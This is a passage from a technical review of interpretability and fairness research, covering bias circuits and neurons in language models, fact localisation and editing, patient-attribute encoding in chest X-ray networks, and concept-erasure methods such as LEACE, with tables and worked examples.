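|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.07 | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.39 | 0.29 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

The other method, which selected neurons active mainly on biased text, reduced bias by only 1–20%, so the choice of neurons matters. But the bias score is the share of wrong answers multiplied by how far those answers lean towards the stereotype, so a model that picked people at random would score zero. Some of Llama's large drop may therefore reflect general damage, although 43% is still well above chance. A comparison with randomly chosen neurons would help to separate general damage from a real reduction in bias.

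In Llama, most of these neurons were in the last two layers, but those for disability bias were more concentrated in early ones. Gamboa and colleagues also compared the top 500 neurons for each language. In Llama, English and Chinese shared 30.6% of them, while Chinese and Filipino shared 12%. They suggest that a language's share of the training data affects where a model represents its biases. The comparison can't establish this, because the Filipino prompts covered only gender and sexuality, and testing fewer kinds of bias could itself explain why the neurons differed.

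### Thirty edges for "us" and "them"

*Localized, unstable, and entangled* combined 165 identities, from "nurses" to "NATO supporters", with four sentence patterns to make 660 prompts. It tested four models and built circuits for prompts about "we" and prompts about "they". It then kept only the 30 highest-scoring edges and measured how far the sentiment score moved from the full model's. A small difference would mean that those edges are nearly enough to produce the score.

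| Model | "We": full score | "We": difference with 30 edges | "They": full score | "They": difference with 30 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.277 | 0.168 (61%) | 0.293 | 0.203 (69%) |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.250 | 0.214 (86%) | 0.289 | 0.220 (76%) |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.175 | 0.142 (81%) | 0.246 | 0.209 (85%) |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.233 | 0.150 (64%) | 0.267 | 0.190 (71%) |

The paper describes this as recovering a substantial portion of the signal, but the circuits left 61–86% of it unaccounted for. Thirty edges are a tiny part of any of these networks, so recovering even part of the signal is notable, though the circuits aren't a complete mechanism.

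The scores also measure how positive the next word is after each kind of prompt, not the gap between "we" and "they". As the paper defines the measure, the "they" prompts scored slightly higher in all four models. The expected gap appeared in longer texts, with sentiment 0.06 to 0.11 higher after "we" in 30-token continuations of 75 prompt pairs per model. The circuits may therefore show where the models produce positive words in general, more than where they treat the two groups differently.

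A second piece of evidence for localisation has a similar problem. Removing the top 5% of edges lowered the total attribution score by at least 90% in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3. But when the study patched those edges, the measured bias fell by only 6% in GPT-2 Small and 35% in Llama-3. The bias is much less concentrated in a few edges than the gradient estimates are.

#### The edges depend on the question

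The study used two kinds of corrupted prompt. One replaced the identity with "abc", and the other kept the identity but changed "we" to "they". For "we" prompts in Llama-3, the 30-edge circuit missed 64% of the score with the first corruption and 79% with the second. This is expected because patching can only find components whose activity differs between the original and corrupted prompts. With the first corruption, patching tests the effect of naming a group, while with the second it tests the effect of belonging to that group.

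Small changes in wording can also change which edges are important. When Chandna and colleagues added "As expected," to the start of their nationality sentences, hardly any of the important edges stayed the same. But the edges for gender bias overlapped substantially between a sentence about a mistake and one about a miracle.

The two studies also place bias in different layers of the same models:

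| Model | Layers | Nationality and gender bias | "Us versus them" bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 2–6 | 6–10 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | mainly 9, 10, 20, 34 and 35 | 18–29 |
| Llama-2 7B | 32 | 0–11 and 30–31 | 16–23 |

They differ in the type of bias, the prompts, the corruption and the score, so any of these could explain the disagreement.

#### Shakespeare moves the circuit

To test whether circuits survive further training, *Localized, unstable, and entangled* fine-tuned the models on the complete works of Shakespeare, which are unrelated to the prompts, and compared the top 300 edges before and after. GPT-2 Small kept about 90% of its edges, and Llama-3 kept about half. GPT-2 Large kept only 10% of the edges for "they" prompts, and Llama-2 kept only 2% of the edges for "we" prompts. Chandna and colleagues had also seen the edges change after training on Shakespeare.

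Training meant to reduce the bias didn't always change the edges more. In GPT-2 Small, it left 98% of the top edges in place. In Llama-3, it replaced all the top edges for "we" prompts but kept 84% of the top edges in a circuit built from both kinds of prompt.

Some of this movement may be an artefact of the ranking. Three hundred edges are less than 0.06% of those in Llama-2, so small changes in many similar scores could replace most of the list. Rescoring an unchanged model with new prompts would show how much the list varies without further training.

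Before fine-tuning, the circuits for "we" and "they" shared 76% of their edges in GPT-2 Small but only 33% in Llama-3. The paper warns against treating this as a trend with model size, because the models also differ in design and training data. All the models in these circuit and neuron studies are far smaller than today's leading ones, and none of the patched models has more than nine billion weights.

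#### Damage to other abilities

If a circuit produced only the bias, disabling it would leave the model's other abilities intact. The study patched the top 1% of edges and, for comparison, the same number of random edges. CoLA tests whether a model recognises grammatical sentences, and HellaSwag tests whether it can choose a sensible continuation. All figures are percentage reductions.

| Model | Bias: top edges | Bias: random | CoLA: top edges | CoLA: random | HellaSwag: top edges | HellaSwag: random |
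|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.2 | 1.6 | 9.3 | 13.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | 14.8 | 5.7 | 12.3 | 15.8 | 23.7 | 29.0 |
| Llama-2 7B | 26.4 | 6.3 | 18.2 | 16.4 | 64.2 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 35.6 | 9.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 | 54.0 | 50.4 |

The top edges affected the bias two to four times as much as random ones, so the ranking did find edges relevant to it. But both sets did similar damage to language ability. The paper concludes that bias and language are entangled, but given the damage from random edges, replacing the activity on thousands of edges may simply break a language model whichever edges they are. In Llama-3, patching the top edges raised perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, by about 101,000. Guessing evenly among all its tokens would give 128,256.

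The damage is sometimes less severe. When Chandna and colleagues patched 3,000 edges in Llama-2, bias fell by 35% on one nationality sentence, while scores on grammar and name recognition barely changed. In GPT-2 Small, both scores fell by more than 20% for a similar reduction in bias. For the other nationality sentence in GPT-2 Large, patching the "biased" edges increased bias by 9%.

### How a real circuit can move

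Suppose edges A and B carry the same signal, and a later layer passes on whichever is larger. For the clean prompt, A is 1.0 and B is 0.9, so the output is 1.0. For the corrupted prompt, both are zero. A slight change in A changes the output but a slight change in B doesn't, so the gradient method gives A a score of 1.0 and B a score of zero.

Keeping only A reproduces the output perfectly, so A appears to be the whole circuit, but patching A alone lowers the output only to 0.9 because B takes over. If unrelated training then lowers A to 0.9 and raises B to 1.0, the behaviour stays the same, but the circuit now consists of B and does not overlap with the old one.

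A small set of components can therefore be enough to carry an effect on one test, even if another set could carry it equally well after a little more training. Language models have this kind of redundancy, as with the six neurons that handle "an" in Llama. Edge A could also carry information about grammar as well as bias, especially if the network stores its features in superposition, and patching it would then disrupt both. The statement "the bias is in these edges" may be true for a particular prompt pair, score and version of the model without identifying a part that an engineer can safely remove.

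### Finding a fact and editing it

Research on factual knowledge tests more directly whether locating information in a model helps to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts in GPT-J. They located each fact with causal tracing, which scrambles the input vectors for a subject such as "The Space Needle", restores the original activity in a few neighbouring layers, and measures how far the probability of the right answer ("Seattle") recovers. They then edited the weights of one feed-forward layer at a time to try to make the model give a false answer.

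Hase and colleagues found little evidence that edits work best in the layers where tracing finds the largest effect, as would be expected if facts have to be edited where they are stored. At layer 6, the usual choice for the first editing method they tested, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. When they repeated the test with four editing methods and five goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance.

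On average, editing achieved more than 96% of the largest possible increase in the false answer's probability at every layer tested except the last. The researchers suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing may still correctly describe where the information normally flows, which is a different question from where an edit will work.

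Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, extended the argument from facts to truthfulness. In a model with seven billion weights, they used probes to choose the 16 of 1,024 attention heads that best separated true answers from false ones. A simple edit to these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to 16 random heads often did nothing. This difference is weaker evidence for a location than it looks, because when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the chosen ones. Of 24 random heads edited one at a time, five matched fine-tuning across all the attention layers.

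These single-head edits are less local than they sound. Wang and Veitch restricted where the edit was added, but its strength could depend on every head in the layer. Their main point still holds: a successful edit at one location is weak evidence about that location unless edits elsewhere fail.

Later work gives some reason to keep using localisation. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), edits to facts about athletes preserved the model's general abilities better when the components were chosen by hand, based on an analysis of the model's mechanism, than when they were chosen by causal tracing or without localisation. On another set of facts, general ability differed little between the methods. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation across layers between tracing effects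 and editing success was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in another.

Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so researchers have no correct answer to check a method against. *LACUNA* (2026) builds a test in which researchers choose the weights that will hold some knowledge before the model learns it. Overlap between a model's representations also seems to affect how much other knowledge is lost when some is removed. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, keeping the data and the three removal methods the same. With every method, less entangled models lost less of the knowledge they were supposed to keep.

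### Neutral answers, biased activity

A model can also give neutral answers while remaining biased internally. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (May 2026), Pearman, Osborne and colleagues asked five models with 7 to 32 billion weights multiple-choice questions about gender. Each question had a stereotyped answer, an opposite one, and the correct one, which was that the answer couldn't be determined from the text. Asking the models to think step by step had mixed effects. It raised Llama's share of correct neutral answers from 43% to 76% on one test, but on another it lowered the share for QwQ, a model trained for reasoning, from 85% to 68%.

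In three related models, step-by-step prompting made some attention heads divide their attention more evenly between stereotyped and opposite words. But small classifiers trained on the residual stream could usually still predict which type of answer the model would choose, even in layers where attention showed little bias. Pearman and colleagues conclude that the bias remains in the representations.

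The classifiers don't quite establish this, because they predicted the model's own choice of answer and so could detect that a neutral answer was coming even if no stereotype remained. The researchers also acknowledge that information may have leaked between the classifiers' training and test data. A stronger test would check whether the stereotyped answer can still be read from the model's activity when it answers neutrally, and whether changing that activity brings the stereotype back.

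The models' written reasoning also casts doubt on their neutral answers. It contained openly biased statements only on SocioEconomicQA, the one test published after all five models' training data had been collected. On the older tests, the models may have learned which answer is expected.

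## Whether an encoded attribute drives predictions, and whether it can be removed

Deep networks can tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray. *Reading Race* (2021) warns that human oversight would be of little help if a diagnostic model relied on this ability. The model could misclassify every Black patient, and the radiologists checking its work might not notice, because they can't tell race from the image and don't usually know it otherwise.

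*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that networks trained only to detect disease in chest, eye or skin images also encode age, race and sex in their last hidden layer. This does not show that their diagnoses depend on that information, just as encoding grammatical properties does not show that BERT uses them in its predictions.

### Do diagnoses depend on race?

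A common test freezes a disease model and trains a new readout to predict race from its features. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) explain why a positive result isn't enough to show that the model uses race to predict disease. Suppose the model has two features, *h*₁ and *h*₂, its disease score is *h*₁ + *h*₂, and race affects only *h*₁ − *h*₂. A new readout can recover race from the difference, but if the sum and the difference are independent, the disease score contains no information about race. Glocker and colleagues compare the method to a medical test that catches every real case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

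They therefore also looked at the errors. They trained networks on two public collections of X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, to recognise diseases and images with "no finding". A false positive for "no finding" means that the model has classified a sick patient as healthy. For each label, they set one threshold for all patients, which gave an overall false positive rate of 20%.

Racial groups in these collections differ in age and in how common each disease is, which can shift error rates even if a model treats similar patients alike. So the researchers also resampled the test images to balance race, age and disease frequency. The table gives false positive rates before and after resampling.

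| Label and collection | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, CheXpert | 20% → 20% | 20% → 20% | 23% → 20% |
| No finding, MIMIC-CXR | 19% → 20% | 17% → 19% | 25% → 21% |
| Fluid around the lungs, CheXpert | 21% → 21% | 19% → 21% | 16% → 18% |
| Fluid around the lungs, MIMIC-CXR | 22% → 22% | 20% → 22% | 15% → 16% |

Most of the disparity for "no finding" came from the make-up of the test sets. Models trained on one collection and tested on the other showed much the same shifts, which supports this. More of the disparity for fluid remained after resampling. On the resampled CheXpert images, the model detected fluid in 72% of the Black patients who had it, compared with 78% of White and 80% of Asian patients.

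Glocker and colleagues also trained networks to predict sex and race alongside disease, from a shared representation. On CheXpert, the false positive rate for "no finding" went from 20% for both sexes to 23% for women and 18% for men. A network that has to represent sex can therefore treat the sexes differently, though this doesn't show that ordinary disease models do.

A third approach is to inspect the latent space directly by plotting the last hidden layer along its first four principal components, checking whether groups of patients are distributed differently, and comparing this with the distribution of the disease scores. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* used these plots to compare a network trained on CheXpert with a foundation model, a general-purpose network that others adapt to their own tasks. The distributions for men and women were clearly shifted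 apart along all four components in the foundation model, but not visibly in the CheXpert network. Such plots can miss a feature that affects predictions but accounts for little variance, like the parity feature in the networks of Lampinen and colleagues.

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* instead measures whether fairness changes as a model encodes an attribute more strongly.

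#### Removing the attribute and measuring the loss

The most direct test is to remove an attribute and check whether diagnosis gets worse. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for 24 attributes in six networks, using 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They used linear regression to subtract the part of each representation that the attribute predicts, then trained new readouts for ten findings.

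The readouts were evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Attribute | AUROC for reading the attribute | Average loss of AUROC on findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

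The attribute that was easiest to read from the representation mattered least to the predictions. The strength of the association between an attribute and a finding in the patient records explained about half the variation in the losses caused by removing attributes. It can't be the full explanation, because race and age had nearly the same average association with the findings, yet removing age caused a loss eight times as large as removing race.

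Removing race also did little for fairness, as the AUROC gap between the best- and worst-served racial groups only fell from 0.071 to 0.070. Kim and colleagues suggest that the groups differ in how often findings occur and how they look, which removing race can't change. Part of the gap may be noise from the smaller groups, since the average AUROC for each group was between 0.752 and 0.767.

These results concern linear readouts on frozen networks. After the removal, a small nonlinear network could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91, so a more flexible disease classifier might still use both attributes.

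### From a gender direction to LEACE

Researchers first tried to remove attributes from word vectors. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues identified a gender direction and projected it out, a method that Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, place among the earliest forms of concept erasure. The differences between paired words such as "she" and "he" give the direction *g*, scaled to length one. Each word vector *h* then becomes

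$$h' = h-(h\cdot g)\,g$$

In an invented example, *g* is (1, 0, 0). The vectors are (−0.6, 0.8, 0.1) for "nurse", (−0.5, 0.7, 0.2) for "receptionist" and (0.6, −0.7, 0.1) for "carpenter". The projection sets every first number to zero, but "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "carpenter". Anyone who knows that "receptionist" leaned female before the projection can guess that "nurse" did too.

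Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that words whose vectors had leaned towards the same gender still clustered together after debiasing.

A 2020 method therefore trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and repeats both steps. *Amnesic Probing* used this method on BERT, which is why it removed so many directions.

LEACE (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) needs only one step. For an attribute with two values, it removes a single direction and gives both groups the same average representation. He, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* why no linear predictor of the attribute can then beat a constant guess. If the group averages are equal, any linear score also has the same average in both groups. With a convex loss, such as the usual classification loss, replacing each score with its group's average can't increase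 the expected loss. Since the two averages are equal, this replacement turns the predictor into a constant guess.

Many transformations equalise the averages, and LEACE is the linear one that changes the representations least, measured by average squared distance:

$$h' = h-\Sigma^{1/2}P\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\mu)$$

Here *μ* is the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) whitens the representation. *P* picks out the direction that separates the groups in the whitened space, and Σ^(1/2) undoes the whitening. If *δ* is the difference between the two group averages, the formula simplifies to

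$$h' = h-\delta\;\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

On average, the fraction is exactly 1 larger in one group than in the other, so subtracting *δ* times the fraction cancels the difference.

Suppose a hospital wants to share representations of ten patients' X-rays for detecting collapsed lungs, without revealing who has a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. The first number in each representation is 1 if the patient has a collapsed lung and −1 otherwise, and the second encodes the presence of a tube in the same way. Four of the five patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, as does one of the five without.

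The average is (0.6, 1) with a tube and (−0.6, −1) without, so *δ* = (1.2, 2). Deleting the second number wouldn't hide the tube, because the first would still average 0.6 in one group and −0.6 in the other. Both numbers have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.6, so LEACE turns (*h*₁, *h*₂) into (*h*₁ − 0.6*h*₂, 0):

| Collapsed lung | Chest tube | Patients | Original | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
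| Yes | Yes | 4 | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0) |
| Yes | No | 1 | (1, −1) | (1.6, 0) |
| No | Yes | 1 | (−1, 1) | (−1.6, 0) |
| No | No | 4 | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0) |

Both groups now average zero. The average squared change is 1.36, compared with 1.53 for simply projecting out the direction of *δ*.

### Hidden overall, visible within each label

Anyone who knows the diagnosis can still tell which patients have a tube, because among patients with a collapsed lung, those with a tube are at 0.4 and the one without is at 1.6. He and colleagues proved in November 2026 that every linear method has this problem. If a two-valued task label and a two-valued attribute are associated, no representation that keeps any linear signal for the task can hide the attribute from linear predictors both overall and within each label.

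The proof takes a few lines. Let *π*₁ be the share of patients with a tube who have a collapsed lung, *π*₀ the same share among patients without a tube, and *b* = *π*₁ − *π*₀. Suppose a linear score hides the tube within each label, so that it averages *g*₁ for all patients with a collapsed lung and *g*₀ for all others, with or without a tube. Its average in attribute group *z* is then *g*₀ + *π_z*(*g*₁ − *g*₀), and the two groups differ by

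$$b\,(g_1-g_0)$$

Hiding the tube overall requires this difference to be zero. Because *b* isn't zero, *g*₁ must equal *g*₀, so the score no longer separates collapsed lungs from healthy ones.

The diagnosis alone also reveals something about the tube. With rates of 80% and 20%, take one random patient with a tube and one without. In 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs, only the patient with the tube has a collapsed lung, so the diagnosis ranks them correctly. In another 32%, both have the same diagnosis, which counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, and in general

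$$\text{ceiling}=\tfrac12+\tfrac{|b|}{2}$$

If a representation reveals nothing about the tube beyond what the diagnosis reveals, no attack can exceed this ceiling. But an attack that stays below it doesn't prove that the representation is safe, because the attacker may have missed information about the tube within each label.

LEACE also makes the task harder for linear readouts. In the toy example, it shrinks the gap in the first number between the two most common kinds of patient from 2 to 0.8, multiplying it by 1 − *b*. With noisier data, a linear readout would confuse the two kinds more often. Removing race or sex from medical representations could likewise hide real differences between groups in how common a disease is.

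He and colleagues propose removing only the differences between attribute groups that have the same task label. In the example, their method turns (*h*₁, *h*₂) into (*h*₁, 0.6*h*₁), which places all patients with a collapsed lung at (1, 0.6) and all others at (−1, −0.6). The representation then predicts the tube only as well as the diagnosis itself does, and it predicts the diagnosis as well as before. Fitting the method requires task and attribute labels, but applying it to new images does not.

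#### Chest tubes and celebrity portraits

They tested both methods on 19,237 radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand, using representations from a network pretrained on chest X-rays. About 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without showed a collapsed lung, which gives a ceiling of 0.886. The table gives AUROC. For each attack on the tube, it reports the better result from a linear and a nonlinear version.

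| What the classifier detects | Original | LEACE | Within-label method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Collapsed lung, linear readout | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small nonlinear network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, but a standard audit would pass the data as safe because the attack score, 0.804, was below the ceiling. The within-label method left the tube about as detectable among patients with the same diagnosis and harmed the linear readout 76% less than LEACE did.

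Most of the performance loss from LEACE occurred where the theory predicts. For a linear readout separating treated collapsed lungs from images with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube, AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.61. For untreated collapsed lungs, it fell only from 0.89 to 0.81. The readout probably got some of its original accuracy on treated patients by using the tube as a shortcut. But the within-label method also beat LEACE on images without any tube, so preserving that shortcut doesn't fully explain its advantage.

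Most of the remaining leakage was nonlinear, which neither method is designed to stop. To isolate the linear part, the researchers fitted both methods on the same images they released. A linear attacker who knew the diagnosis then scored 0.56 and 0.53 within the two labels after LEACE, and 0.50 and 0.48 after the within-label method. The within-label method lost this advantage when both methods were fitted on other images. Images with a tube but no collapsed lung are rare, and the within-label method had only about 100 of them to estimate a direction from.

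An older method, which subtracts whatever regression on the attribute predicts, made the attribute easier for a nonlinear attacker to recover, raising the attacker's AUROC within labels by 0.07 to 0.14 compared with the original representations. Kim and colleagues removed race and sex in a similar way, which may partly explain why a nonlinear network could predict both so well afterwards.

The second test used four image networks and 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. After LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the method, but attackers who knew the task label reached 0.86 to 0.90 on new images. This is mostly evidence that nonlinear attackers can defeat LEACE. The theorem's prediction is about linear attackers, who reached 0.58 on average for one of the networks (CLIP) and 0.62 for the most strongly associated third of the pairs.

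The within-label method helped mainly in that third, where it removed about two thirds of the harm LEACE caused on pairs of images that differ in both attributes. For weakly associated attributes it did slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it can remove two directions instead of one. Over all 85 attribute pairs, the gain wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. An engineer can estimate in advance how much harm LEACE will cause, because predictions from the original representations explained 92–96% of the variation in that harm across attribute pairs.

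Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, also try to keep the task label readable when an attribute is erased. They measure how much harder the label is to read after LEACE erases the attribute, then train a transformation that reduces this interference before the erasure. They report that worst-group accuracy rose by about 22 points on average at a similar level of leakage.

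### Erasing nonlinear traces

Two groups can have the same average and still be distinguishable. If every member of one group has the value 0, and the other group is split evenly between −1 and 1, both groups average 0, but squaring the values separates them. Nonlinear erasure is meant to make the groups' whole distributions match.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, keep a chosen number of directions and discard the rest. They choose the directions by minimising a distance between the groups:

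$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

Here *x* and *x*′ are random members of one group and *y* and *y*′ of the other. The similarity *k* is largest for identical points and approaches zero for distant ones. The distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Applying LEACE first gave the best results, since matching distributions alone did a poor job of removing strong linear signals.

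Simai and colleagues published a different approach in October 2026. An encoder compresses each representation into a code, and a decoder reconstructs the representation from the code and the person's gender. Because the decoder receives the gender, the encoder can leave it out of the code without making the reconstruction worse. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on any statistical dependence between the code and gender.

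Both studies used Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 online biographies, each labelled with a gender and one of 28 professions. They applied their methods to BERT's representations and then trained nonlinear classifiers to recover each label. Always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time in the first study's version of the data and 53.7% in the second's.

| Representation | Classifier | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
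|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | neural network | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger, 150 directions | neural network | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger, 50 directions | neural network | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Simai and colleagues | neural network | 55.6% | 73.3% |
| Simai and colleagues | support vector machine | 54.3% | 75.4% |
| Simai and colleagues | nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 74.8% |

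In the 2026 study, gender accuracy after erasure was only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points above the baseline, while profession accuracy was still 73–75%. This is a much better trade-off than in the 2025 study, though the two studies used different classifiers, and Simai and colleagues reported the best of five training runs. Erasure was less complete on some other language models, such as Llama, where gender accuracy was about 63% and profession accuracy about 81%.

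A classifier's failure to predict an attribute doesn't prove that the attribute is gone. After erasing race, inferred from dialect, from two collections of tweets, Simai and colleagues also ran a statistical test for remaining dependence on race. The test found no dependence in any of 20 samples of 1,000 tweets. With samples of 5,000, it found dependence in 13 of 20 for one collection and 10 of 20 for the other.

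Their guarantee of perfect erasure also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute. Professions aren't independent of gender. Suppose 10% of the women in a collection are nurses but only 2% of the men. If a representation contains no information about gender, any classifier that uses it must label the same share of women and men as nurses, so it must miss some female nurses, wrongly label some men as nurses, or both.

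The second part of the theorem by He and colleagues is a similar result about leakage. If a representation is independent of an attribute but still informative about an associated binary task label, someone who knows the label can always learn something about the attribute from the representation. Better nonlinear erasure can't avoid this, because the conflict comes from the goal of hiding the attribute across the whole population.

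Removing encoded attributes has so far improved measured fairness but reduced accuracy. Saillenfest and Lemberger compared how often a classifier recognised women's and men's professions. With the original representations, the gap between women and men closely followed the share of women in each profession (correlation 0.84). With 250 directions kept, the correlation fell to 0.13, the typical gap fell from 16 to 11 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 79.5% to 70.1%.

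Even after 50 directions were removed, when gender accuracy was within a point of the baseline, the predicted professions of women and men still differed. The differences in the share assigned to each profession added up to 0.29, down from 0.57 before erasure. Erasure was therefore incomplete, and these results don't show what complete erasure would do. He and colleagues measured leakage within task labels only after linear erasure, so the evidence of such leakage for nonlinear methods comes from their proof.
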